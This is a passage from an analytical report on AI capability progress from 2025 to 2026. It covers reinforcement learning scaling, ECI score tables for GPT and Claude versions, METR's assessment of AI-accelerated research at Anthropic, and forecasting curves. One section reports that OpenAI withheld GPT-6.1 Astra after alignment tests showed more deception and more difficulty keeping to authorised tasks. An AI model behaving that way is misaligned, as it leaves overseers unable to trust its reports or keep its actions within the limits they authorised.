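OpenAI could have kept the larger base model and applied the new methods to it, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning requires a supply of good training problems and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release soon, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build one. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, but Epoch AI gives this reason less weight because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

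OpenAI has not published the figures needed to compare the effects of reinforcement learning and a larger base model. It's also unclear which computation to count toward a model's training. If a large model generates training examples for a smaller one, some of the computation used to train the large model arguably belongs in the smaller model's total.

### GPT-6 and the return to larger runs

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the easy gains from post-training would run out within about a year and OpenAI was adding a great many GPUs. It acknowledged that training problems or a shortage of good data could prevent the increase.

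The prediction was right. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the training run was its largest ever and had used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That comparison includes GPT-4.5. The number of GPUs alone wouldn't be conclusive, since GPT-4.5 may have used nearly as many, but Astra trained on Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips, as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports.

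OpenAI credits both pre-training and reinforcement learning for Astra's abilities but has not said how it divided computation between them. There is some evidence that pre-training helped. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark as saying that tests during pre-training pointed to a bigger jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra than from earlier models to Sol, though Clark gave no figures. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists ECI scores of 166 for the finished Astra and 162 for Sol.

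### Why reinforcement learning can't keep growing so fast

When reinforcement learning uses only a small share of training computation, a developer can multiply it by ten without adding much to the total. In Ord's example, it starts at 1% of the computation used for pre-training. The following totals extend his example.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute, with pre-training as 1 | Increase in the total |
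|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| Equal | 2 | 82% |
| 10 times | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 times | 101 | 9.2 times |

Even if each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the same improvement, the first adds almost nothing to total training compute, while the fourth makes the total about nine times as large. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one generation of GPT to the next. By November 2025, developers had already increased it by roughly that much while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total training cost by nearly a million.

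Epoch AI had made a similar argument soon after o3's release. Reinforcement learning compute that increases tenfold every four months grows a thousandfold a year, but total training compute was growing only about fourfold a year. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, its compute can't grow much faster than the total does. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, slowing from thousandfold to fourfold annual growth cuts the yearly improvement from scaling reinforcement learning by four-fifths.

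The timing depends on how much computation developers were already using for reinforcement learning, which most of them keep secret. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used about 20% as much computation as V3's pre-training. Based on DeepSeek's own GPU hours, the figure for R1 and R1-Zero together was 5.5%, which left more room for increases than Epoch AI thought. Other companies scaled up quickly. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord believed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that they could afford at most one or two more tenfold increases.

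Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026, questioning the slope more than the arithmetic. Ord's figures come from a few points on charts for one competition, and developers had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was so cheap. One study at a much smaller scale found that a better algorithm gave more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. Better training problems may also have helped.

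So far, the expected slowdown has not appeared in the best models' scores. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 15 points a year. That matches the pace that Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports for the period since April 2024. DeepSeek's V4 Flash probably gained at least 5 points from new post-training alone in the summer of 2026, though DeepSeek was still catching up with stronger models.

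Ord could still be right about reinforcement learning. He allowed for another jump or two after GPT-5, and Astra also benefited from OpenAI's largest training run. If developers are now paying for larger training runs to keep up the pace they once achieved with cheap reinforcement learning, scores could keep rising at the same rate while each point costs far more.

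## GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude since August 2025: a new version every few weeks

OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In the eleven months after GPT-5 it released six more versions, about one every eight weeks. The table gives Epoch AI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for all of them except GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding version that scored 156.2 in February 2026.

| OpenAI model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Change |
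|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed point of the scale | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7 to 155.1 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 | +2.4 |

The total gain was 11 points, or 12 points a year. The 90% interval for that gain is about 9 to 14 points.

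Anthropic's best models improved by 15 points in just over a year, from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.8, and then by several more points with Claude Fable 5.

| Anthropic model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.0 | 140.9 to 144.5 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 144.4 | 142.3 to 146.2 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0 to 152.7 | +5.5 |
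| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 | +5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | 154.1 to 157.7 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 | +1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | +4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 | −0.9 |

In August 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 scored almost 6 points below GPT-5, but by July 2026 Opus 5 and Sol were half a point apart.

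Many of these steps are too small to measure individually. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the change excludes zero in only five of the twelve steps (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5), but the total gains are far larger than the errors. The steps were uneven: Opus 4.5 and 4.6 brought more than 10 of Anthropic's 15 points, while GPT-5.1 brought no gain.

A new OpenAI version typically raised scores about as much as giving the old one more inference compute. GPT-5.4 Pro had reached GPT-5.5's score seven weeks before GPT-5.5 came out, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, slightly more than Sol did in July.

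Neither company has disclosed which of these versions have a new base model. But the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark compared pre-training results for Sol with those for earlier models, which suggests that OpenAI had pre-trained a new base for Sol or for a model not long before it. Other versions could also have new bases despite the short gaps between releases, since DeepSeek pre-trained V3 in under two months.

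Frequent releases also shorten each model's time at the top of the index. GPT-4 led for about a year and o1 for just over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year amounts to about 2 points in seven weeks. A change of leader doesn't always mean that a rival company has caught up. Of the seven changes between GPT-5 and Fable 5, four were from one OpenAI model to another, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by only 0.3 points.

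### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after its largest training run. In a later edition of the index than the one used above, Epoch AI scores Astra at 166 and Sol at 162. This 4-point gain in two months is larger than any of OpenAI's steps from GPT-5 to Sol, but GPT-5.2 had gained 3.7 points in 28 days. On the ECI, the new generation's gain looks similar to those of the better updates.

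Results on individual tests vary far more. These come from the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 (attacks on recently found flaws) | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
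| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra also costs more than Sol. At launch, OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token, though Astra needs fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that at maximum effort Astra cost about 60% more per task on general work and 15% more on coding, where it used a third as many tokens. When OpenAI released Astra, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent. It says the new harness and model together finish web tasks 1.9 times as fast.

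### How two indices can disagree

Artificial Analysis publishes a general index that combines many benchmarks. On version 4.1.1, Astra scored 61.2, level with Sol and 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. In the company's results dated 9 September, Astra scored 53, level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points ahead of Sol. All three models scored lower in the September results, which suggests the company used a newer edition of the index with harder tests.

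The choice of tests can easily produce such a difference. Between Sol and Astra, an index averaging GPQA Diamond, BrowseComp and LifeSciBench would rise by 1 point, while one averaging the two Terminal-Bench tests and AutomationBench would rise by 29. GPQA Diamond and BrowseComp had little room left for improvement, but LifeSciBench had plenty, so Astra was hardly better at the kind of biology it tests.

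An index's result also depends on how it combines scores. In a plain average of percentages, Astra's 1.4-point gain on GPQA Diamond counts for only 7% as much as its gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The ECI uses odds instead. Astra's odds of a correct answer rose from about 17.5 to 1 to 24 to 1 on GPQA Diamond, a factor of 1.4, and by a factor of 2.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The ECI compares the logarithms of these factors, so if the two benchmarks had equal slopes, the GPQA gain would count for 38% as much as the other. The ECI therefore gives more weight than a plain average to the last few points near the top of a test, which is sensible if those questions are the hardest but unhelpful if some of them have wrong answer keys.

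Two testers can also get different results from the same benchmark. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, OpenAI reports 74.1% for Astra and 72.7% for Sol, while Artificial Analysis found 68% for Astra and 72% for Sol. On AutomationBench, OpenAI found a gain of 23 points, while Artificial Analysis found 9 using its own implementation. OpenAI reports the highest score across effort settings. The harness can affect scores even more, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

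Finally, an index can reward more than correct answers. One of Artificial Analysis's tests also measures how often a model invents an answer when it doesn't have the right one. Astra's rate fell from 92% to 51%, while its accuracy rose by only 4 points. An index that penalises invented answers would therefore show a much larger improvement than one that only counts correct answers.

Astra also fell by about 45 rating points on a test of office tasks across 44 occupations. On the usual chess rating scale, a 45-point gap means judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra may have stopped too early, since it took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45.

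### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model reportedly showed more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, the same month as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

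Release dates therefore reflect safety decisions as well as progress. If GPT-6.1 was more capable than Astra, OpenAI had made a gain by October that does not appear in the public record. A rate calculated from releases would place the whole improvement in November and count work that OpenAI had already done for the unreleased GPT-6.1 as part of GPT-6.2's gain.

### Whether a larger training run explains the Mythos jump

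In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff had already been using. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the model scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research but gave few details.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers several possible causes. Anthropic had been behind its rivals and may just have caught up. Mythos may have learned general skills for agent work that help on many benchmarks. AI may have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, though Todd doubted it at the time. Or Anthropic may have increased training compute more than usual. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which would fit a model about five times as large.

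The price is weak evidence of the model's size, since it also depends on demand and on how many chips the company can spare. But if the estimate is right, the training run was much larger. A model five times as large needs about five times the compute to train on the same text, and 25 times if the text grows in proportion. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored almost 9 points above the first GPT-4o after a far larger pre-training run, so a jump of several points from size alone is plausible.

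A larger training run and faster research lead to different gains in the following months. Suppose a company has been gaining 13 points a year, and a bigger model adds 5 points once. The company gains 18 points that year and seems to be improving 1.4 times as fast, but the next year it gains 13 again. If its research has instead doubled in speed, it gains 26 points in both years.

The models that followed Mythos are therefore the best test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models can be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after. He argues that this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, which raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. A larger training run may well explain much of the jump at Mythos, but it is a poor explanation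 for the fast progress that continued afterwards.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The public learned of the unreleased models from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

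According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

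METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. This partly avoids the problem with launch dates, because the record still includes models the company never released, dated to when they came into use.

METR then compared the slopes of Anthropic's index scores before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much better than the evidence that its pace doubled.

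METR notes that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like a speed-up. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's models gained 20.4 points, or about 13 a year. From Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 15.6 points, or 22 a year, 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends with Opus 5 in July instead, the rate is 18 a year, or 1.4 times as fast. Both estimates show faster progress, but moving the end date by six weeks changes the size of the increase noticeably.

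### What Anthropic redacted

METR based its conclusion on more than benchmarks, but Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

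Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Readers have to trust METR for much of the case, and there are some reasons to do so. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it does not seem to have been looking for one. Anthropic's figures were also close to METR's. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

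The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

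### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) stresses that the causes seem to have changed over the year. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. That figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

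AI mostly contributes by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides one measure of that help. It reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated that the figure still implies that researchers' total output had more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Colleagues at METR disagreed.

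### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling researchers' speed

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

A model's ability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the developer uses that compute. Researchers improve only the efficiency. Suppose that before the acceleration, more compute and better methods each contributed half a unit of progress a year. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, it still contributes half a unit. For total progress to double to two units a year, better methods have to contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. If compute had contributed only a third of the earlier progress, the factor would be 2.5.

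Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a simple relation in which labour and experiments matter equally:

$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

Unless the supply of compute for experiments also speeds up, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the increase in the rate of discovery by using a factor of 2 to 3, which gives 4 to 9 times as much labour.

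Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in compute and hiring made up for this. A faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new rate of progress. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra guesses that researchers now need to be about ten times as fast. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way and have to wait for one another's results.

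The second column below shows how fast methods must improve, and the third shows how much faster researchers must work to achieve this. Both assume an even split between compute and methods and leave out the third step.

| Overall progress | Better methods | Researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
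| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress corresponds to a tenfold range for researchers' speed. The row for 1.7 is the most relevant to AI's contribution, because Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from METR's doubling and 80% share that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's figure. METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence. If the staff were only 3 times as fast, the same two formulas would give an overall speed-up of about 1.4, and something other than AI would have to account for the rest of the doubling.

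The square root is another weak point. If experiments matter more than labour, so that the labour term has a power of 0.3 instead of 0.5, tripling discovery takes 39 times as much labour. With a power of 0.7, it takes less than 5 times as much. The general argument holds for any reasonable power, but the figure of ten depends heavily on which one is used.

### What critics dispute

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic suggested that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that the company would be indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, without any AI. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. Staff can honestly report enormous gains in coding while slower parts of their work,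 such as waiting for a training run, hardly change. By October they were reporting three times as much again, but it is unclear how much of the increase was real.

A more direct objection is that the acceleration is real but has a different cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that progress at the top of the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Almost all of that speed-up came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. Since each company sped up once, by about the same factor, the natural explanation is that both got the same boost from reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

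Epoch AI's figures fit this account fairly well. OpenAI gained about 16 points a year from o1-preview to GPT-5 and 12 a year from GPT-5 to Sol, or about 15 if Astra is included. OpenAI had strong coding agents throughout 2026, so if such agents double the speed of research, we would expect its progress to have accelerated somewhat too.

The theory has to explain why Anthropic's progress sped up only well after February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning only later. METR had separate data on training compute for pre-training and reinforcement learning, so it could have examined this possibility, but its detailed reasons for crediting AI are redacted. METR already concedes part of the objection, since it thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. The remaining dispute is about what sustained the pace in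 2026. The published index scores can't settle it, because a lasting boost from reinforcement learning would produce the same line as a lasting boost from AI assistance.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI helps to improve AI but doubts that the process can sustain itself. In September, before METR's assessment, he estimated that the effect of better AI on further progress would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong for the process to sustain itself, because each advance takes more resources than the last. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's finding weakens the case that AI research is not speeding up at all, but it doesn't refute Naam's main argument, because AI assistance could double the pace of progress once and then only keep up with the growing difficulty of the work.

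## How well these rates predict the next gain

Between November 2022 and September 2026, AI assistants improved by 0.1 to 8 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scores used for this table come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, except in part of the first row and all of the last row.

| Case | Start | End | Months | ECI change | Points per month | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
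| ChatGPT to GPT-4 | Nov 2022 | Mar 2023 | 3.4 | +7 to +13 | 2 to 4 | New base model, pre-trained before ChatGPT's launch |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | Mar 2023 | Apr 2024 | 12.9 | +1.4 | 0.1 | Post-training and probably a new base model |
| GPT-4o updates | May 2024 | Nov 2024 | 6.3 | +0.6 | 0.1 | Post-training |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet update | Jun 2024 | Oct 2024 | 4.1 | +4.3 | 1.1 | Mostly post-training |
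| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | May 2024 | Feb 2025 | 9.5 | +8.8 | 0.9 | Much larger pre-training run |
| DeepSeek V3 to R1 | Dec 2024 | Jan 2025 | 0.8 | +6.6 | 8.0 | Reinforcement learning and longer answers |
| DeepSeek V3 update | Dec 2024 | Mar 2025 | 2.9 | +4.0 | 1.4 | Very likely post-training |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro update | Apr 2026 | Aug 2026 | 3.6 | +5.9 | 1.6 | Probably post-training |
| o1-preview to GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | Aug 2025 | 10.8 | +14.2 | 1.3 | Reinforcement learning and inference compute |
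| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Aug 2025 | Jul 2026 | 11.0 | +11.1 | 1.0 | Not disclosed |
| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5 | May 2025 | Jul 2026 | 14.1 | +18.6 | 1.3 | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Jul 2026 | Sep 2026 | 1.8 | about +4 | about 2 | Larger training run and reinforcement learning |

The first row gives a range because the September data have no score for the 2022 version of GPT-3.5. The gain is 13 points when measured from the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It is 7 points in an older edition of the index, which Epoch AI used for an earlier study and which lists GPT-3.5 at 118.6 and GPT-4 at 125.8. The last row uses rounded scores from a newer edition.

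The table leaves out gains from tools, because the index doesn't score GPT-4 with Code Interpreter separately. Forecasts of these gains are even less certain; the one by Lifland, Becker and Campos had a tenfold range.

### One model's rate against the industry's

Since September 2024, the best available score has risen by 14 points a year, or 1.2 a month. DeepSeek's score rose nearly seven times as fast from V3 to R1. Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, and GPT-4o improved at about a sixth of that rate.

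Extending one model's early rate can give badly wrong predictions. GPT-4's score fell by 4.3 points between March and June 2023. At that rate, it would have fallen to 108 by April 2024, but GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 that month.

The frequent releases since August 2025 allow a fairer test. A forecaster could have predicted each new version's gain by assuming that its company would keep improving at the rate of its latest step. This method can be tested on nine releases, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol and from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. These exclude GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Fable 5, which belong to separate lines.

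| Forecasting rule | Average error over nine releases |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 3.2 points |
| Company's latest rate continues | 2.7 points |
| Company improves by 14 points a year | 1.2 points |

A company's latest rate of improvement predicted its next score only slightly better than assuming the score would not change. The worst forecast came after GPT-5.2, which gained 3.7 points in 28 days. At that pace, GPT-5.4 would have scored 164, but it scored 156.5.

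The industry rate did much better, and it did not need hindsight. A straight line through the six models that set records between September 2024 and August 2025, from o1-mini to GPT-5, already rises by 14 points a year. (The forecaster would have had slightly different scores at the time, since Epoch AI keeps re-estimating them.)

These rates are hard to extrapolate partly because short intervals magnify measurement error, as they did for the Gemini 2.5 Pro snapshots. Progress is also uneven, because a company that has just released the results of a long project may have little ready for the next version.

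### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

The industry's rate of progress has also varied. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up and which kind of curve would have predicted it best.

The study used four measures. The first was the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which rises in a straight line if the horizon doubles at a steady rate. Epoch AI built the other two: a mathematics index from several benchmarks and competitions, and an index from the coding test WeirdML V2.

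It then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the equations, $y$ is the score, $t$ is time in years, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a+bt$ | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | The pace may change once |
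| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$ | Acceleration, with its strength set by $p$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Acceleration proportional to the pace |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Infinite progress at a fixed date |

A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later scores. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison. The first cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

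Before running the test, Epoch AI chose the error over the following six months as its main criterion. It used the root mean square error, which squares each miss before averaging, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones.

It also repeated the test with four ways of selecting the data. One of them filled in a value for every day between record-setting releases, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

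Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. The curve that fit best overall separated reasoning models from the others, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures. When Epoch AI tested the rankings by removing one observation or a tenth of the days at a time, a different curve could often fit best. Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

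WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change of pace.

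The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way in other areas. The only measure that developers had not been training for was an exception to the speedup, which supports the warning but is weak evidence by itself.

"Reasoning" is also a loose name for what changed in late 2024. Developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer written reasoning within a few months of each other, and the trend doesn't show how much each contributed. Epoch AI's earlier study dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and found a 90% increase in pace. For the time horizon, it found a 40% increase in pace in October. The April date may come from the method, because a sudden jump in September will move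 the bend earlier if the fit has to join its two lines without a gap.

### Predicting GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI refitted the two lines with ECI scores from 1 September 2026. The line for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, rises by 14. When OpenAI released o1-mini, the second line was already almost 5 points above the first, or about nine months of progress at the first line's pace.

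OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Epoch AI collected the data. The trend value for that day was 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

The forecast was accurate, but it was a weak test of the trend. The last model in the fit, Fable 5, had come out only 86 days earlier. The line rises by just 3.3 points in that time, while the interval is almost 9 points wide.

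| Assumed pace after Fable 5 | Forecast for 3 September 2026 | Within the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 162.5 | Yes |
| 6 points a year | 163.9 | Yes |
| 14 points a year | 165.8 | Yes |
| 28 points a year | 169.1 | Yes |

Astra's score would have fallen within the interval whether progress had stopped, slowed to its old pace or doubled. The interval also applies only to models that set a new record, so a model that scored below Fable 5 would not have counted against the forecast. Astra's score comes from a newer edition of the index, in which Sol's score is about a point higher.

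A longer forecast is more informative. The line through the six record-setting models up to GPT-5 gives 162.1 for 9 June 2026, ten months after GPT-5's release. Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5. The old pace of 6 points a year would have given about 155. The line through the six models also gives 165.4 for Astra's release date, 0.6 below Astra's score.

But the method failed badly one year earlier. A line through the record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, rises by just over 2 points a year. Extending the line to 16 April 2025 gives 130.6, but o3, which OpenAI released that day, scored 147.1.

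The difference was the arrival of reasoning models. Nothing in the earlier scores showed that they were coming. Epoch AI chose where to split its trend after they arrived, so the split helps a forecaster decide which line to extend after a new training method arrives, but not predict when that will happen.

Even an accurate forecast of the overall score may not predict improvement in a particular kind of work. On Epoch AI's separate scales, Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a gain of 2 points over Sol on its index of coding agents. A programmer who expected a four-point gain based on the ECI might have noticed little change except the lower token use.

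### METR's shrinking doubling time

METR has published progressively higher estimates of how fast time horizons grow. A doubling time of $d$ months means horizons multiply by $2^{12/d}$ in a year.

| Published | Doubling time | Growth per year | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | Models since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times | Models since 2023, on a larger set of tasks |
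| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | A further revision, with far longer tasks |

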